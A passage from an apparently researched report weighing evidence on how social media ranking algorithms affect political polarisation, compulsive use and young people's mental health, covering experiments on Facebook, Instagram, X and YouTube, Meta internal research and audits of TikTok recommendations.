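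One likely reason is that political posts made up only about 7% of the median Facebook user's feed. Someone who sees 267 posts a day, the control-group average in Nyhan and colleagues' study, would see about 18 political ones, roughly half of them from like-minded sources. Cutting that half by a third removes three or four posts a day, and people also get political news from television, friends and other websites. For ethical reasons, the researchers only reduced like-minded content. Increasing it might have had a larger effect.

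Other experiments from the project gave similar results. Removing reshared posts cut the amount of political news people saw, including news from untrustworthy sources, but did not significantly affect polarisation. A paper published in July 2026 found that removing untrustworthy sources from people's feeds did not measurably change their beliefs. Most users rarely saw such sources anyway. A misinformation researcher not involved in the study warns in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) that technology companies may use the result to clear themselves of blame.

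### Meta's emergency measures

During the 2020 experiments, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes, which affected the ranked feed they used for comparison.

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used separate Facebook data to estimate the effect of the changes. From election day until early March 2021, the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months. Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the changes had applied throughout the experiment and caused the whole 24% drop, the gap without them would have been about 22%. The gap would probably have been larger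 than that, because the experiment began almost six weeks before the election.

Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that the two datasets define untrustworthy sources differently and do not cover exactly the same dates. A surge in election misinformation could also have hidden part of the measures' effect. Still, their analysis is good evidence that the 2020 ranked feed restricted untrustworthy sources more than usual for part of the experiment. It is weaker evidence against the results on attitudes. Nobody has shown that Facebook's normal ranking would have polarised people, although the comparison with a chronological feed cannot rule out that possibility.

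The critics also object that a company could change its algorithm while researchers are studying it. Meta had agreed not to block any findings, and the academics took no payment from the company. Iyer quotes Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed to observe its work, as calling the studies "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path-breaking". But Wagner also said Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

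### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Facebook and Instagram experiments took people off a ranked feed that most had used for years. If that feed had already changed their opinions, a few months without it might not change them back. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested both moving people off the ranked feed and moving people onto it. They did not need X's cooperation, because X lets users choose whether their feed is ranked.

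In July 2023 the researchers recruited Americans through the polling company YouGov. All of them used X at least several times a month, and about 76% were already using the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds for the next seven weeks and offered them $2.50 to use it and return for a second survey. 4,965 people completed both surveys.

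| Result in the second survey | Stayed on chronological (626 people) | Switched to ranked (580) | Stayed on ranked (1,918) | Switched to chronological (1,841) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considered the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Expressed anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
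| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |

Among people who started on the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised the priority they gave to issues such as immigration, crime and inflation by 4.7 percentage points. It made them 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. These figures differ slightly from the table because of rounding. Switching also led people to use X more.

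Among people who started on the ranked feed, switching to the chronological one had no significant effect on any of these outcomes. Neither switch changed affective polarisation (dislike of the other side), support for a party or well-being. The ranked feed therefore seems to have changed people's opinions on particular issues but not their attitudes to the parties.

### Why switching off might not reverse the effect

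Gauthier and colleagues think the effect lasts partly because people follow accounts they find through the ranked feed. For some participants, a browser extension saved the first 100 posts they would have seen in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. The ranked feed also had more posts from political activists (27.3% against 21.5%) and far fewer from news organisations (11.3% against 26.7%).

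The researchers then checked whom 2,387 participants followed. Among those who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of people who switched to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. The share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was also 9 percentage points higher for those who switched, so they would continue to see those posts if they later turned the algorithm off. People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not significantly change whom they followed.

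This explanation fits the data, but the evidence for it is thin. Only 556 of the people whose accounts the researchers checked had started on the chronological feed, so the difference between 8.0% and 11.7% is about ten people. Since only about one in ten followed any conservative account, the explanation is unlikely to cover the whole effect. People may simply keep an opinion once they have formed it, whatever they see next.

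The experiment also did not switch the algorithm on and then off again for anyone. Nature Asia's press summary *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) says the effects persist after people return to a chronological feed, but the researchers inferred this from two different groups of people.

Studies in which people stopped using Facebook give this explanation some indirect support, because leaving removes the followed accounts as well as the ranking. Deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. In 2020 it may have slightly reduced support for Trump, but that result did not meet the standard of evidence the researchers had set in advance.

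### How reliable is the X result?

The main findings rest on the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed. Plausible effects range from 0.7 to 8.7 points for policy priorities, 0.8 to 10.2 for the Trump investigations and 1.8 to 13.0 for Zelensky. Each effect could therefore be close to zero or nearly twice the headline figure. Testing many outcomes also makes it more likely that some will appear significant by chance, so Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. The index moved 0.12 standard deviations to the right. If the feed had no effect, chance would produce a shift at least this large about four times in a thousand.

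The asymmetry is also unlikely to be due to chance. The group that started on the ranked feed was three times as large as the other group, so its result is more precise. If switching the ranked feed off had moved the index as far left as switching it on moved the index right, the experiment would almost certainly have detected the change.

However, people who choose a chronological feed are unusual. In this sample, they were older, more likely to be white and college-educated, and heavier users of X. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results. But they may also differ in ways the survey did not measure, such as how much control they want over what they see, which could make them react differently to the same posts. The experiment therefore cannot show that a typical new user would respond as they did.

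About 18% of people who completed the first survey did not complete the second, and people told to switch feeds were slightly more likely to drop out. This could create a false effect if, for instance, liberals who disliked the ranked feed left the study. The researchers calculated how much the extra dropouts could have changed the results under extreme assumptions, and concluded that the dropouts did not explain the findings.

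Compliance is a smaller concern. About 85% of participants said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time, and among those who ran the browser extension, 89% were on the right feed. Non-compliance usually makes an effect look smaller, because it makes the groups being compared more alike. Participants knew which feed they were using, which might have influenced their answers, but those who switched off the algorithm also knew, and their answers did not change.

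The effects seem to come from Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to be sure. Democrats' views hardly moved, even though the conservative share of political posts rose more for them (from 5.4% to 9.3%) than for Republicans and independents (from 52.4% to 54.2%). This may be because conservative posts persuade mainly people already open to them, or because the move from news organisations to activists matters more than the balance between left and right.

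The findings apply to X in mid-2023, more than six months after Elon Musk bought it and about a year before he endorsed Trump. X has since replaced its ranking model, so the current feed's effect could differ in size or kind.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching between two feeds changes many things at once. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in Science in November 2025) tested a narrower change, to only the position or number of hostile political posts in X's ranked feed. During the 2024 presidential campaign, the researchers recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans whose feeds contained at least some politics. A browser extension intercepted each person's feed, and a language model checked the political posts for eight attitudes, such as support for undemocratic practices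 or opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of these attitudes, and such posts made up about 11% of what participants saw.

The extension left everyone's feed unchanged for three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down some people's feeds and inserted extra ones into others', while control groups kept their normal feeds. Moving hostile posts down cut exposure to them by 91%, and inserting extra ones raised it by 23%.

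The day after the experiment ended, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare this to about three years' change in American society, which makes a shift of two points in a hundred sound large. Nobody knows whether the shift lasted. The estimates are also uncertain, and their plausible ranges run from almost zero to more than four degrees. This uncertainty may be why a 23% increase in hostile posts seemed to have as much effect as a 91% cut.

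In surveys inside the feed, people also reported feeling about five points less angry, on a 100-point scale, when they saw fewer hostile posts, and about five points angrier when they saw more. The difference was no longer significant in a survey after the experiment. Three-quarters of participants said the extension had not affected their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

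An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain said the experiment directly challenges the 2020 results. The experiment shows that ranking can affect polarisation, but the researchers chose posts they expected to polarise people. Switching to a chronological feed removes some hostile posts, adds others and makes many unrelated changes, so it is a much weaker test of the same idea.

### YouTube recommendations

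Critics worry that YouTube leads viewers to more and more extreme videos (a "rabbit hole") and that it keeps showing people videos they already agree with (a "filter bubble"). Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested both ideas in four experiments with 8,883 people, reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*.

The researchers built a website that looked like YouTube and used real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In the three filter-bubble experiments, participants watched a first video and then repeatedly chose the next from four recommendations. For some people, three of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for others the four were evenly split. The fourth experiment tested the rabbit-hole effect by assigning people a sequence of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more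 extreme.

The recommendations changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed, but had no substantial effect on their policy views, hostility to the other side or trust in the media. The first video, which the researchers assigned at random, did affect the opinions of people with moderate views. This suggests that the surveys could detect at least some changes of opinion.

The slanted recommendations were more one-sided than YouTube's own, so the results are good evidence that a single session of this kind does not radicalise people in large numbers. But each person watched for only 15 to 30 minutes, and Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from long use or on a small number of vulnerable people. They also mention a longer experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges towards more balanced news changed what people watched but had no detectable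 effect on their attitudes.

### Why the results can all hold

In experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X, taking people off a ranked feed did not measurably change their politics. Only X's ranked feed has been tested on people who were not already using one, so nobody knows whether switching Facebook's algorithm on would have had an effect.

The platforms also differ in how much politics people see. Politics made up about 7% of the median Facebook feed in 2020, but about half of the posts that the browser extension collected from X users in 2023. A change in ranking is more likely to influence political opinions when more of the feed is political. Facebook began reducing political content further in 2021, so the 2020 results may not describe its later feed.

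Some opinions are also easier to change than others. People may have felt the same way about a party for decades but hold only a weak opinion about a new criminal investigation or a foreign leader. That could explain why X's ranked feed changed opinions on current events but not affective polarisation. It cannot fully explain the Facebook results, because those experiments also measured positions on issues and found no change. Researchers would need to run the same experiment on several platforms at once to find out how much of the difference between the X and Facebook results is due to the platform, the period or the participants' starting point.

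### What individual-level experiments cannot detect

Like companies' A/B tests, these experiments cannot detect an effect that reaches both groups equally. Suppose ranking rewards angry posts, and politicians respond by becoming angrier everywhere, including on television. If this makes everyone five degrees colder towards the other party, an experiment comparing people with ranked and chronological feeds will find no difference between them.

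This possibility is realistic. The Polish party that told Facebook it had become more negative after the 2018 ranking change would have shown the same posts to users of either feed. News organisations might also change their headlines to suit the algorithm, or publish less about politics when political stories get fewer views. As in Twitter's own experiment, people in the 2020 chronological group still saw posts that friends had found through ranked feeds.

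Computer models can explore some of these collective effects. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) models how Italian Twitter users retweeted politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022. The model first estimates which posts each user sees, then how likely the user is to retweet them. In a simulation where everyone had a chronological feed, users spread their retweets across more accounts, and the audiences of different accounts overlapped more. An experiment that measures only individuals' attitudes could miss a change like this in the debate as a whole.

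However, Pisani and colleagues did not measure opinions, and their model exaggerates how divided the real audiences were. The model also treats the posts of politicians and news outlets as fixed, so it cannot show how they would respond to a different feed. To measure that response, a company would have to change the ranking for whole regions or countries, compare them with similar places where the ranking stayed the same, and run the test long enough for politicians and publishers to adapt. Most experiments so far have lasted three months or less, though one test of five alternative algorithms ran for six.

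Experiments that begin today also cannot show what happened in the years when most people first joined social media. By 2020, the participants had already chosen their friends, pages and groups, often with the help of Facebook's recommendations. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that effects differed between newer and long-time users, but they could not observe what anyone believed before joining.

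## Do people use these products more than they want to?

Many people use these products more than they want to. In a 2020 experiment, American adults cut their social media use when researchers let them set limits on their own phones. The researchers estimated that self-control problems accounted for 31% of social media use. About half of that figure comes from direct measurement and the rest from a model. In another experiment, many students who used TikTok or Instagram would have paid to have the app switched off for everyone on their campus, including themselves. There is much less evidence on how far ranking, or any single feature such as infinite scroll, causes unwanted use.

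### Heavy use, habit, problematic use and addiction

Heavy use means only that someone spends a lot of time on an app. A musician who promotes concerts on Instagram for three hours a day is a heavy user but may be happy with that. Economists call something a habit when using it more now makes a person want it more later. Habits can also be harmless, as when someone keeps returning to a forum because they have made friends there. Use is problematic when a person finds it hard to control and it interferes with sleep, school, work or relationships.

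*Social Media Use in Youth* (Velez, Rached and colleagues, 2026), an American Psychiatric Association guide for clinicians, cites research that separates heavy use from problematic use. Young people whose use was intense but not problematic reported more support from friends than less active users did. Those with problematic use were less satisfied with life and school, and reported less support from their families. Parents therefore can't tell from screen time alone whether a child has a problem.

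Clinicians disagree about whether to call the worst cases addiction. Gambling disorder is an official diagnosis, and the World Health Organization also recognises gaming disorder, but neither of the two main diagnostic manuals includes social media addiction. Anna Lembke, a psychiatrist who directs addiction programmes at Stanford, uses the term. She testified in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta that clinicians were seeing "an explosion" of people addicted to digital media (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026). Velez and colleagues prefer "problematic social media use" because it avoids treating routine behaviour as an illness, though the signs they list include withdrawal and relapse. In *Digital Dilemmas* (2026), Bediou, Nguyen-Danse and colleagues also warn against moral panic. The Cato Institute, a libertarian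 think tank, argues that an official diagnosis would settle who pays for treatment but not the scientific question.

Calling social media addictive could do some harm by discouraging people from trying to cut down. Psychiatric Times (2026) describes research in which users overestimated how addicted they were, and those who thought themselves more addicted felt less able to control their use. But people who have already tried and failed to cut down may also be more likely to call themselves addicted. The same article gives estimates of addiction among teenagers that range from 5% to 20%. Psychiatric News notes that clinicians have no defined criteria for the diagnosis, so a wide range is unsurprising.

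### An experiment with payments and limits

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) uses an economic definition of addiction, under which a product is addictive if it is habit-forming and people use it more than they would have chosen in advance. Researchers can measure both conditions without diagnosing anyone.

They recruited American adults through Facebook and Instagram adverts that did not mention phones or social media. The final sample was 1,933 people. Participants installed software that recorded which apps they used and for how long, but not what they looked at. The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for an average of 153 minutes a day. They call all of this social media, although browsers accounted for 44 of the 153 minutes. At the start, 42% of participants said they used their phones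 the right amount. Nearly everyone else said they used them too much, and on average those people wanted to cut down by about a third.

To test for habit, Allcott and colleagues offered a randomly chosen quarter of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than participants who weren't offered the money, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. If the apps were not habit-forming, use should have returned to normal as soon as the payments stopped.

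To test for self-control problems, the researchers let a randomly chosen 60% of participants set a daily time limit for each app, starting the next day. When the time ran out, the app closed. Most people then had to wait between 2 and 20 minutes for more time, or could not get any more that day. Using the limits was optional and unpaid, yet 78% of the group still had limits tight enough to affect them in the last three weeks of the study. The group's use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, they would have given up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

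People with perfect self-control would gain nothing from such a limit, because they could stop without it. In the two-selves model, the limit lets the reflective self restrain the impulsive one. But about half of the time people saved went to other apps on the same phone, for which they were less likely to have set limits. Their total phone use therefore fell by much less than 22 minutes.

### How the estimate reaches 31%

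The limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day in their first three weeks, which Allcott and colleagues treat as the direct effect of temptation. Temptation also has an indirect effect, because giving in today strengthens the habit. The researchers estimated the habit's strength from how quickly the effect of the payments faded. An extra minute of use a day in one three-week period leads to about 0.34 extra minutes a day in the next, 0.10 in the one after, and smaller amounts later, for a total of about 0.49.

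If temptation disappeared for good, each minute a day that people saved would therefore save them another 0.49 through a weaker habit. That saving would weaken the habit further, and so on:

total effect = 24.3 ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

share of use = 48 ÷ 153 ≈ 31%

The direct effect alone is 16% of use, so nearly half of the 31% estimate depends on the model of habit. Under that model, the limits should have reduced use by more each week as people's habits weakened, but their effect shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the final week. People may have lost motivation, or habits may respond differently to limits than to payments. On the other hand, the estimate could be too low, because it assumes that the limits removed all temptation, which is unlikely when many people could override them. Most of the researchers' alternative calculations gave higher figures.

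People also differ widely from this average. In a later policy paper, also called *Digital addiction* (2026), Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes to daily use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A single time limit for everyone would therefore restrict many people who do not need one.

The policy paper puts the cost of this overuse at about $20 billion a year in the United States. It also cites estimates that a single platform is worth from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year to American users, so people can overuse an app and still be better off than without it.

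The experiment took place early in the pandemic, involved only adults, and did not include TikTok among its six apps. The researchers also guided people through setting their limits, which probably made the limits more effective than a feature buried in a phone's settings. Most importantly for this report, they did not change how any app ordered its posts. The 31% covers every source of temptation, including messages from friends and the phone itself, and nobody knows how much of it comes from ranking.

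### When users would pay for everyone to leave

People can also be unhappy with an app without lacking self-control. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 1,000 American college students in 2023. The researchers asked TikTok and Instagram users how much money they would need to give up their account for four weeks while everyone else stayed. On average, users asked for $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. To encourage honest answers, the researchers told students that their choices might be carried out.

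They then asked about a plan under which all participating students at the same university, including the person answering, would leave the platform for four weeks. On average, users would have paid $24 for this to happen on TikTok and $6 on Instagram, rather than asking for money. 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to pay.

Combining the two sets of answers gives a rough value for each situation:

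| Situation | Average value to a TikTok user | Average value to an Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody on campus uses the app | $0 | $0 |
| Everyone uses it, including this student | −$24 | −$6 |
| Everyone uses it except this student | −$79 | −$53 |

Economists usually infer that people benefit from a product if they keep using it when they could stop. The students' use shows that they prefer being on TikTok to being the only one who has left (−$24 against −$79), but not that they are better off than if TikTok did not exist. A student might join Instagram because friends arrange parties there, and then find those friends harder to reach any other way. That student would count as a satisfied customer in the company's retention figures and in an A/B test.

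In *Product market traps in social media* (2026), Bursztyn and colleagues report that fear of missing out was the most common reason users gave for staying on an app they wished did not exist. Among these users, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok named it as their main reason. The researchers also asked students about map apps, which people can use perfectly well alone. The students valued the existence of these apps, and only 5% would have preferred a world without them, so the results for TikTok and Instagram probably do not reflect a general dislike of phones or technology companies.

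The exact size of the trap is uncertain. Only about half of the students who started the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and they may have been unusually keen to see the apps go. The researchers promised to carry out the mass deactivation only if two-thirds of a university's students joined, and participants put the chance of this at about 45% for Instagram. Answers also depended on the question. When the researchers simply asked whether users would prefer a world without the app, 33% of TikTok users said yes, compared with the 60% who would have paid. For Instagram, 57% said yes, compared with the 46% who would have paid. Still, at least 33% of users wanted the app gone on every measure.

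These students may be using the app as much as they intend to, because everyone else is on it, so an app timer would do little for them. Changing the ranking might not help them either, because their friends would still be on Instagram if its feed were chronological. Bursztyn and colleagues want regulators to restrict features that make people afraid of being left out, but their experiment did not test any particular feature.

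### Features that work with ranking

Infinite scroll loads new posts as the user nears the bottom of the screen, which removes the natural stopping point that numbered pages provide. Autoplay starts the next video by itself, so the viewer has to act to stop rather than to continue. Ranking makes both features more effective, because the system picks a next item that it predicts the user will watch. Notifications bring back people who have closed the app. Like counts give people a reason to keep checking their posts.

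These features can prolong use without making users worse off. In their 2026 paper, Allcott and colleagues distinguish addictive features, which people would choose in advance not to have, from features that are simply engaging. Autoplay could be either, since it is convenient for someone playing music during dinner but a nuisance for someone trying to go to bed. Allcott and colleagues call for more research on the distinction.

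The experiments with chronological feeds tested ranking separately from these features. People spent less time on Facebook and Instagram when ranking was removed. On X, switching ranking on increased use, but switching it off made no significant difference. This is good evidence that ranking can prolong use, but it does not show how much of the extra time people regretted. People probably welcomed some of it, since Twitter users in the 2023 audit rated ranked tweets slightly higher overall than chronological ones.

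### Meta's research on its own users

The New Mexico lawsuit made some of Meta's internal research public. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court describes a slide from May 2020 with an arrow from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions", and another from there to "Less Time Spent". The slide is good evidence that people at Meta saw notifications as a way to keep use up, but it doesn't measure the effect. On Pinterest, however, use rose when the company sent fewer messages.

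Witnesses also described an internal Meta report from 2018 that called autoplay, endless scroll, low-value notifications and count updates "addictive-like". This shows Meta knew of the concern years before the lawsuit. It is weaker evidence that each feature causes overuse, because the term was a description by staff rather than an experimental finding.

In August 2022, a Meta presentation on late-night use reported that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use, and that 7.4% used the app at hours when it was probably replacing sleep. Meta did not assess these teenagers clinically, so the 18.3% is not a rate of addiction. It will include some who had no serious difficulty, and may leave out others whose problems did not show up in the behaviour Meta counted.

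Another internal presentation, from June 2023, reported that younger users were the most likely to feel that the app interfered with their lives. It also said that "teen ranking is especially driven by engagement terms", meaning that teenagers' feeds relied especially heavily on predicted engagement. This does not prove that the ranking caused the interference, because teenagers may find it harder than adults to stop using any app.

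The court went further and found that Meta had designed features to maximise engagement and that those features harmed teenagers, a conclusion that rests partly on disputed evidence about mental health. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who testified as an expert on social media algorithms, said Meta commonly relied on very short experiments and could instead measure long-term value. Short experiments tend to miss slow effects such as lost sleep and regret.

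## Do these systems harm the mental health and safety of young people?

Social media probably makes young people's mental health slightly worse on average, and it exposes some of them to serious harm. It is far less clear how much of this harm comes from ranking. People often merge three claims that need separate evidence: that using social media harms young people, that ranking causes the harm, and that some users suffer badly even if the average effect is very small. An experiment in which people quit Instagram can show whether the app affects them, but not whether the cause is its ranking, its messages or their friends' photos.

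### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Heavy users of social media are more depressed on average, but depressed people may also turn to social media more. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) addressed this problem by using Facebook's gradual release. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and then at other colleges before it opened to the public in September 2006. The study combined the dates Facebook arrived at 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a national survey of student health.

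The researchers compared the change in mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges whose access stayed the same. In an invented example, if depression rose from 25% to 28% where Facebook arrived and from 25% to 26% elsewhere, the estimated effect would be two percentage points. This comparison removes the influence of lasting differences between colleges and of any national trend. It could mislead if mental health was already worsening faster at the colleges that got Facebook early. The researchers therefore also compared students at the same college who had had access for different lengths of time, and found that those with longer access had worse mental health.

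Facebook's arrival on campus worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, equivalent to the number with depression rising from 25 in every hundred to about 27. The effect was largest among students whose age, sex and similar characteristics already put them at higher risk. It was also larger for poorer students and those living off campus. Facebook also changed students' beliefs about how much their peers drank. Braghieri and colleagues think the most likely explanation for the harm is that Facebook led students to compare their own lives unfavourably with other people's.

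This is strong evidence that social media can harm young adults. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out that Facebook in 2004 had profiles and friend lists but no feed of content, so the evidence doesn't show that ranking causes the harm. If anything, it suggests some of the harm would remain on a service without ranking. It also can't show how TikTok affects a 13-year-old.

### Experiments on quitting

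The largest experiment on quitting social media was part of the research by Meta and outside academics around the 2020 US election. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults. The researchers offered a randomly chosen 27% $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and offered the others $25 to stay off for the first week only. Afterwards, both groups reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

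Leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Facebook gain would move someone in the middle of the population above about 52% of it, and is roughly a fifth of the gain from an average psychological treatment, such as a mindfulness course. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the many outcomes they had tested. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 standard deviations, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

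People who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and those who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of theirs. The experiment therefore mostly compared Facebook and Instagram with TikTok, YouTube and other apps, many of which also rank by engagement. If all of these apps are equally harmful, swapping one for another would show no effect. The participants also left while their friends stayed, which has its own drawbacks, as the students in Bursztyn and colleagues' study showed when they put a price on leaving TikTok.

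Smaller trials report larger benefits. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, a preprint, combines 35 randomised studies with 7,160 participants, mostly of college age, who typically cut down on social media for one to three weeks. Symptoms of depression fell by 0.22 standard deviations. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* reports a similar fall of 0.28. But participants know whether they have been told to cut down, and many expect to feel better if they do. Allcott and colleagues reduced this problem by asking both their groups to quit for at least a week.

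The smaller trials are also imprecise. They average about 200 people, or 100 per group, so chance alone would often produce a difference of 0.14 standard deviations. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.06 takes more than 4,000 people per group. If journals are more likely to publish trials with striking results, the average of the published ones will be too high. Small samples may also partly explain the inconsistent and contradictory findings that *Social media use and adolescent mental health* reports in its survey of 72 earlier reviews.

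Other reviewers have found no benefit. PsyPost reports that Laura Lemahieu and colleagues combined experiments in which adults gave up social media completely and found no improvement. The psychologist Chris Ferguson concluded that the average effect of such experiments is "no different from zero". Shores of Academia's *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments* attributes his conclusion to an invalid design and wrong data. In After Babel's *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments*, two of Ferguson's critics acknowledge criticism that they themselves had given small and large studies equal weight.

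Cutting down on social media may work better than quitting. In *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms*, only the trials of limited use showed a significant benefit, although the difference between those and the trials of complete abstinence could be due to chance. One plausible reason, given in *Ten Myths About the Effect of Social Media Use on Well-Being*, is that people who quit also lose information, support and news of their friends.

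None of these experiments shows what ranking does to teenagers, and no comparable experiment has tested the feeds of 14-year-olds. The nearest evidence comes from adults on X. Their well-being did not change measurably when Gauthier and colleagues switched the ranked feed on or off, but Piccardi and colleagues found that people felt less angry while they saw fewer hostile posts.

### Why researchers disagree

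Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, is the best-known advocate of the view that social media is a major cause of teenage distress. *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) makes two claims. The first is that social media is unsafe for teenagers today, partly because it exposes them to bullying, sexual predators and violent videos, which few researchers dispute. The second is that its spread in the early 2010s contributed substantially to the rise in teenage depression and anxiety that followed. Haidt and Rausch accept that this historical claim is harder to establish. Jean Twenge, a psychologist who testified for New Mexico in its lawsuit against Meta, holds a view similar to Haidt's.

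Candice Odgers, another psychologist, replied in a 2024 *Nature* review of Haidt's book that researchers looking for large effects had found only small or inconsistent ones, or none. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski calculated from surveys of about 355,000 teenagers that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded in 2023 that the research did not show that social media causes changes in adolescent health across the population. Their report also listed other proposed explanations for the decline in teenagers' mental health, including gun violence, poverty and isolation.

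Part of the dispute is about how to interpret small correlations, which can look negligible or substantial depending on how they are expressed. *Digital Media Use and Child Health and Development* (Teague, Somoray and colleagues, 2026) combined up to 153 studies that followed children over time. Social media use had a correlation of 0.09 with depression, which means that it accounted for less than 1% of the variation in depression. If half of all teenagers were heavy users and 20% of all teenagers were depressed, the same correlation would mean that 23.6% of heavy users were depressed, against 16.4% of the others. Heavy users would then be 44% more likely to be depressed.

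Neither figure shows that social media caused the difference. Only about a fifth of the results that Teague and colleagues collected accounted for how the children were doing at the start, which means many results could partly reflect unhappy children using social media more. The link with depression remained when they kept only the best studies, and it was stronger at ages 12 to 15 than at 6 to 11.

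International comparisons don't settle the historical question either. Helliwell, Layard and colleagues (2026), in *Executive summary*, an overview of that year's World Happiness Report, note that young people have become much less happy in North America and Western Europe. Elsewhere their happiness has not fallen relative to adults', even though social media is just as common. Haidt and Rausch cite a survey of 15-year-olds in which life satisfaction fell significantly in 40 of 47 countries and territories between 2015 and 2018. The two sets of figures cover different ages and periods, so both can be right. World Happiness Report (2026) adds that, across 47 countries, the gap in life satisfaction between students who feel they belong at school and those who don't is about six times as large as the gap between light and heavy users of social media. That comparison is also correlational, and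 heavy use could weaken a student's sense of belonging.

The two sides also disagree about how much proof to demand. Haidt and Rausch ask readers to decide which conclusion is more likely, as a civil jury would, because they think that wrongly declaring social media safe would do far more damage than making children wait until 16 for an account. This is a reasonable argument about policy, but it gives little weight to what an isolated teenager would lose by waiting, and it does not strengthen the evidence about the 2010s. Experts also draw on different studies. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) found that three prominent reports on the subject had less than 1% of their sources in common.

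There is fairly good evidence that social media does a small amount of harm on average, at least among young adults, but much weaker evidence that it is the main cause of the rise in teenage distress.

### Small averages can hide serious harm

An average effect of 0.06 standard deviations could mean that everyone feels very slightly worse, or that 3% of users feel worse by two standard deviations, a severe decline, while the other 97% are unaffected. Harm to some users can also be offset in the average by benefit to others. In an internal Meta study of six countries, cited by Haidt and Rausch, a third of teenage girls felt that Instagram worsened their problems with body image, while 22% felt it helped. These are the girls' own judgements, but they show why an average near zero would not prove that an app is harmless.

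Some harms hardly appear in studies of mood. Another internal survey, also cited by Haidt and Rausch, found that 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. Researchers can establish without a controlled experiment that a child who was blackmailed or groomed has come to harm, but they need other evidence to find out whether ranking brought the child and the offender together, or repeatedly showed a vulnerable child dangerous posts.

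### What teenagers' accounts are shown

Auditors test what a feed shows vulnerable teenagers by creating new accounts with a teenager's age and recording the recommendations. For its 2022 report *Deadly by Design*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, set up TikTok accounts with a stated age of 13 in four English-speaking countries. Its researchers paused on and liked videos about body image and mental health. TikTok showed suicide content to one account within 2.6 minutes and eating disorder content to another within eight minutes. Accounts with "loseweight" in their username received far more videos about self-harm than the others.

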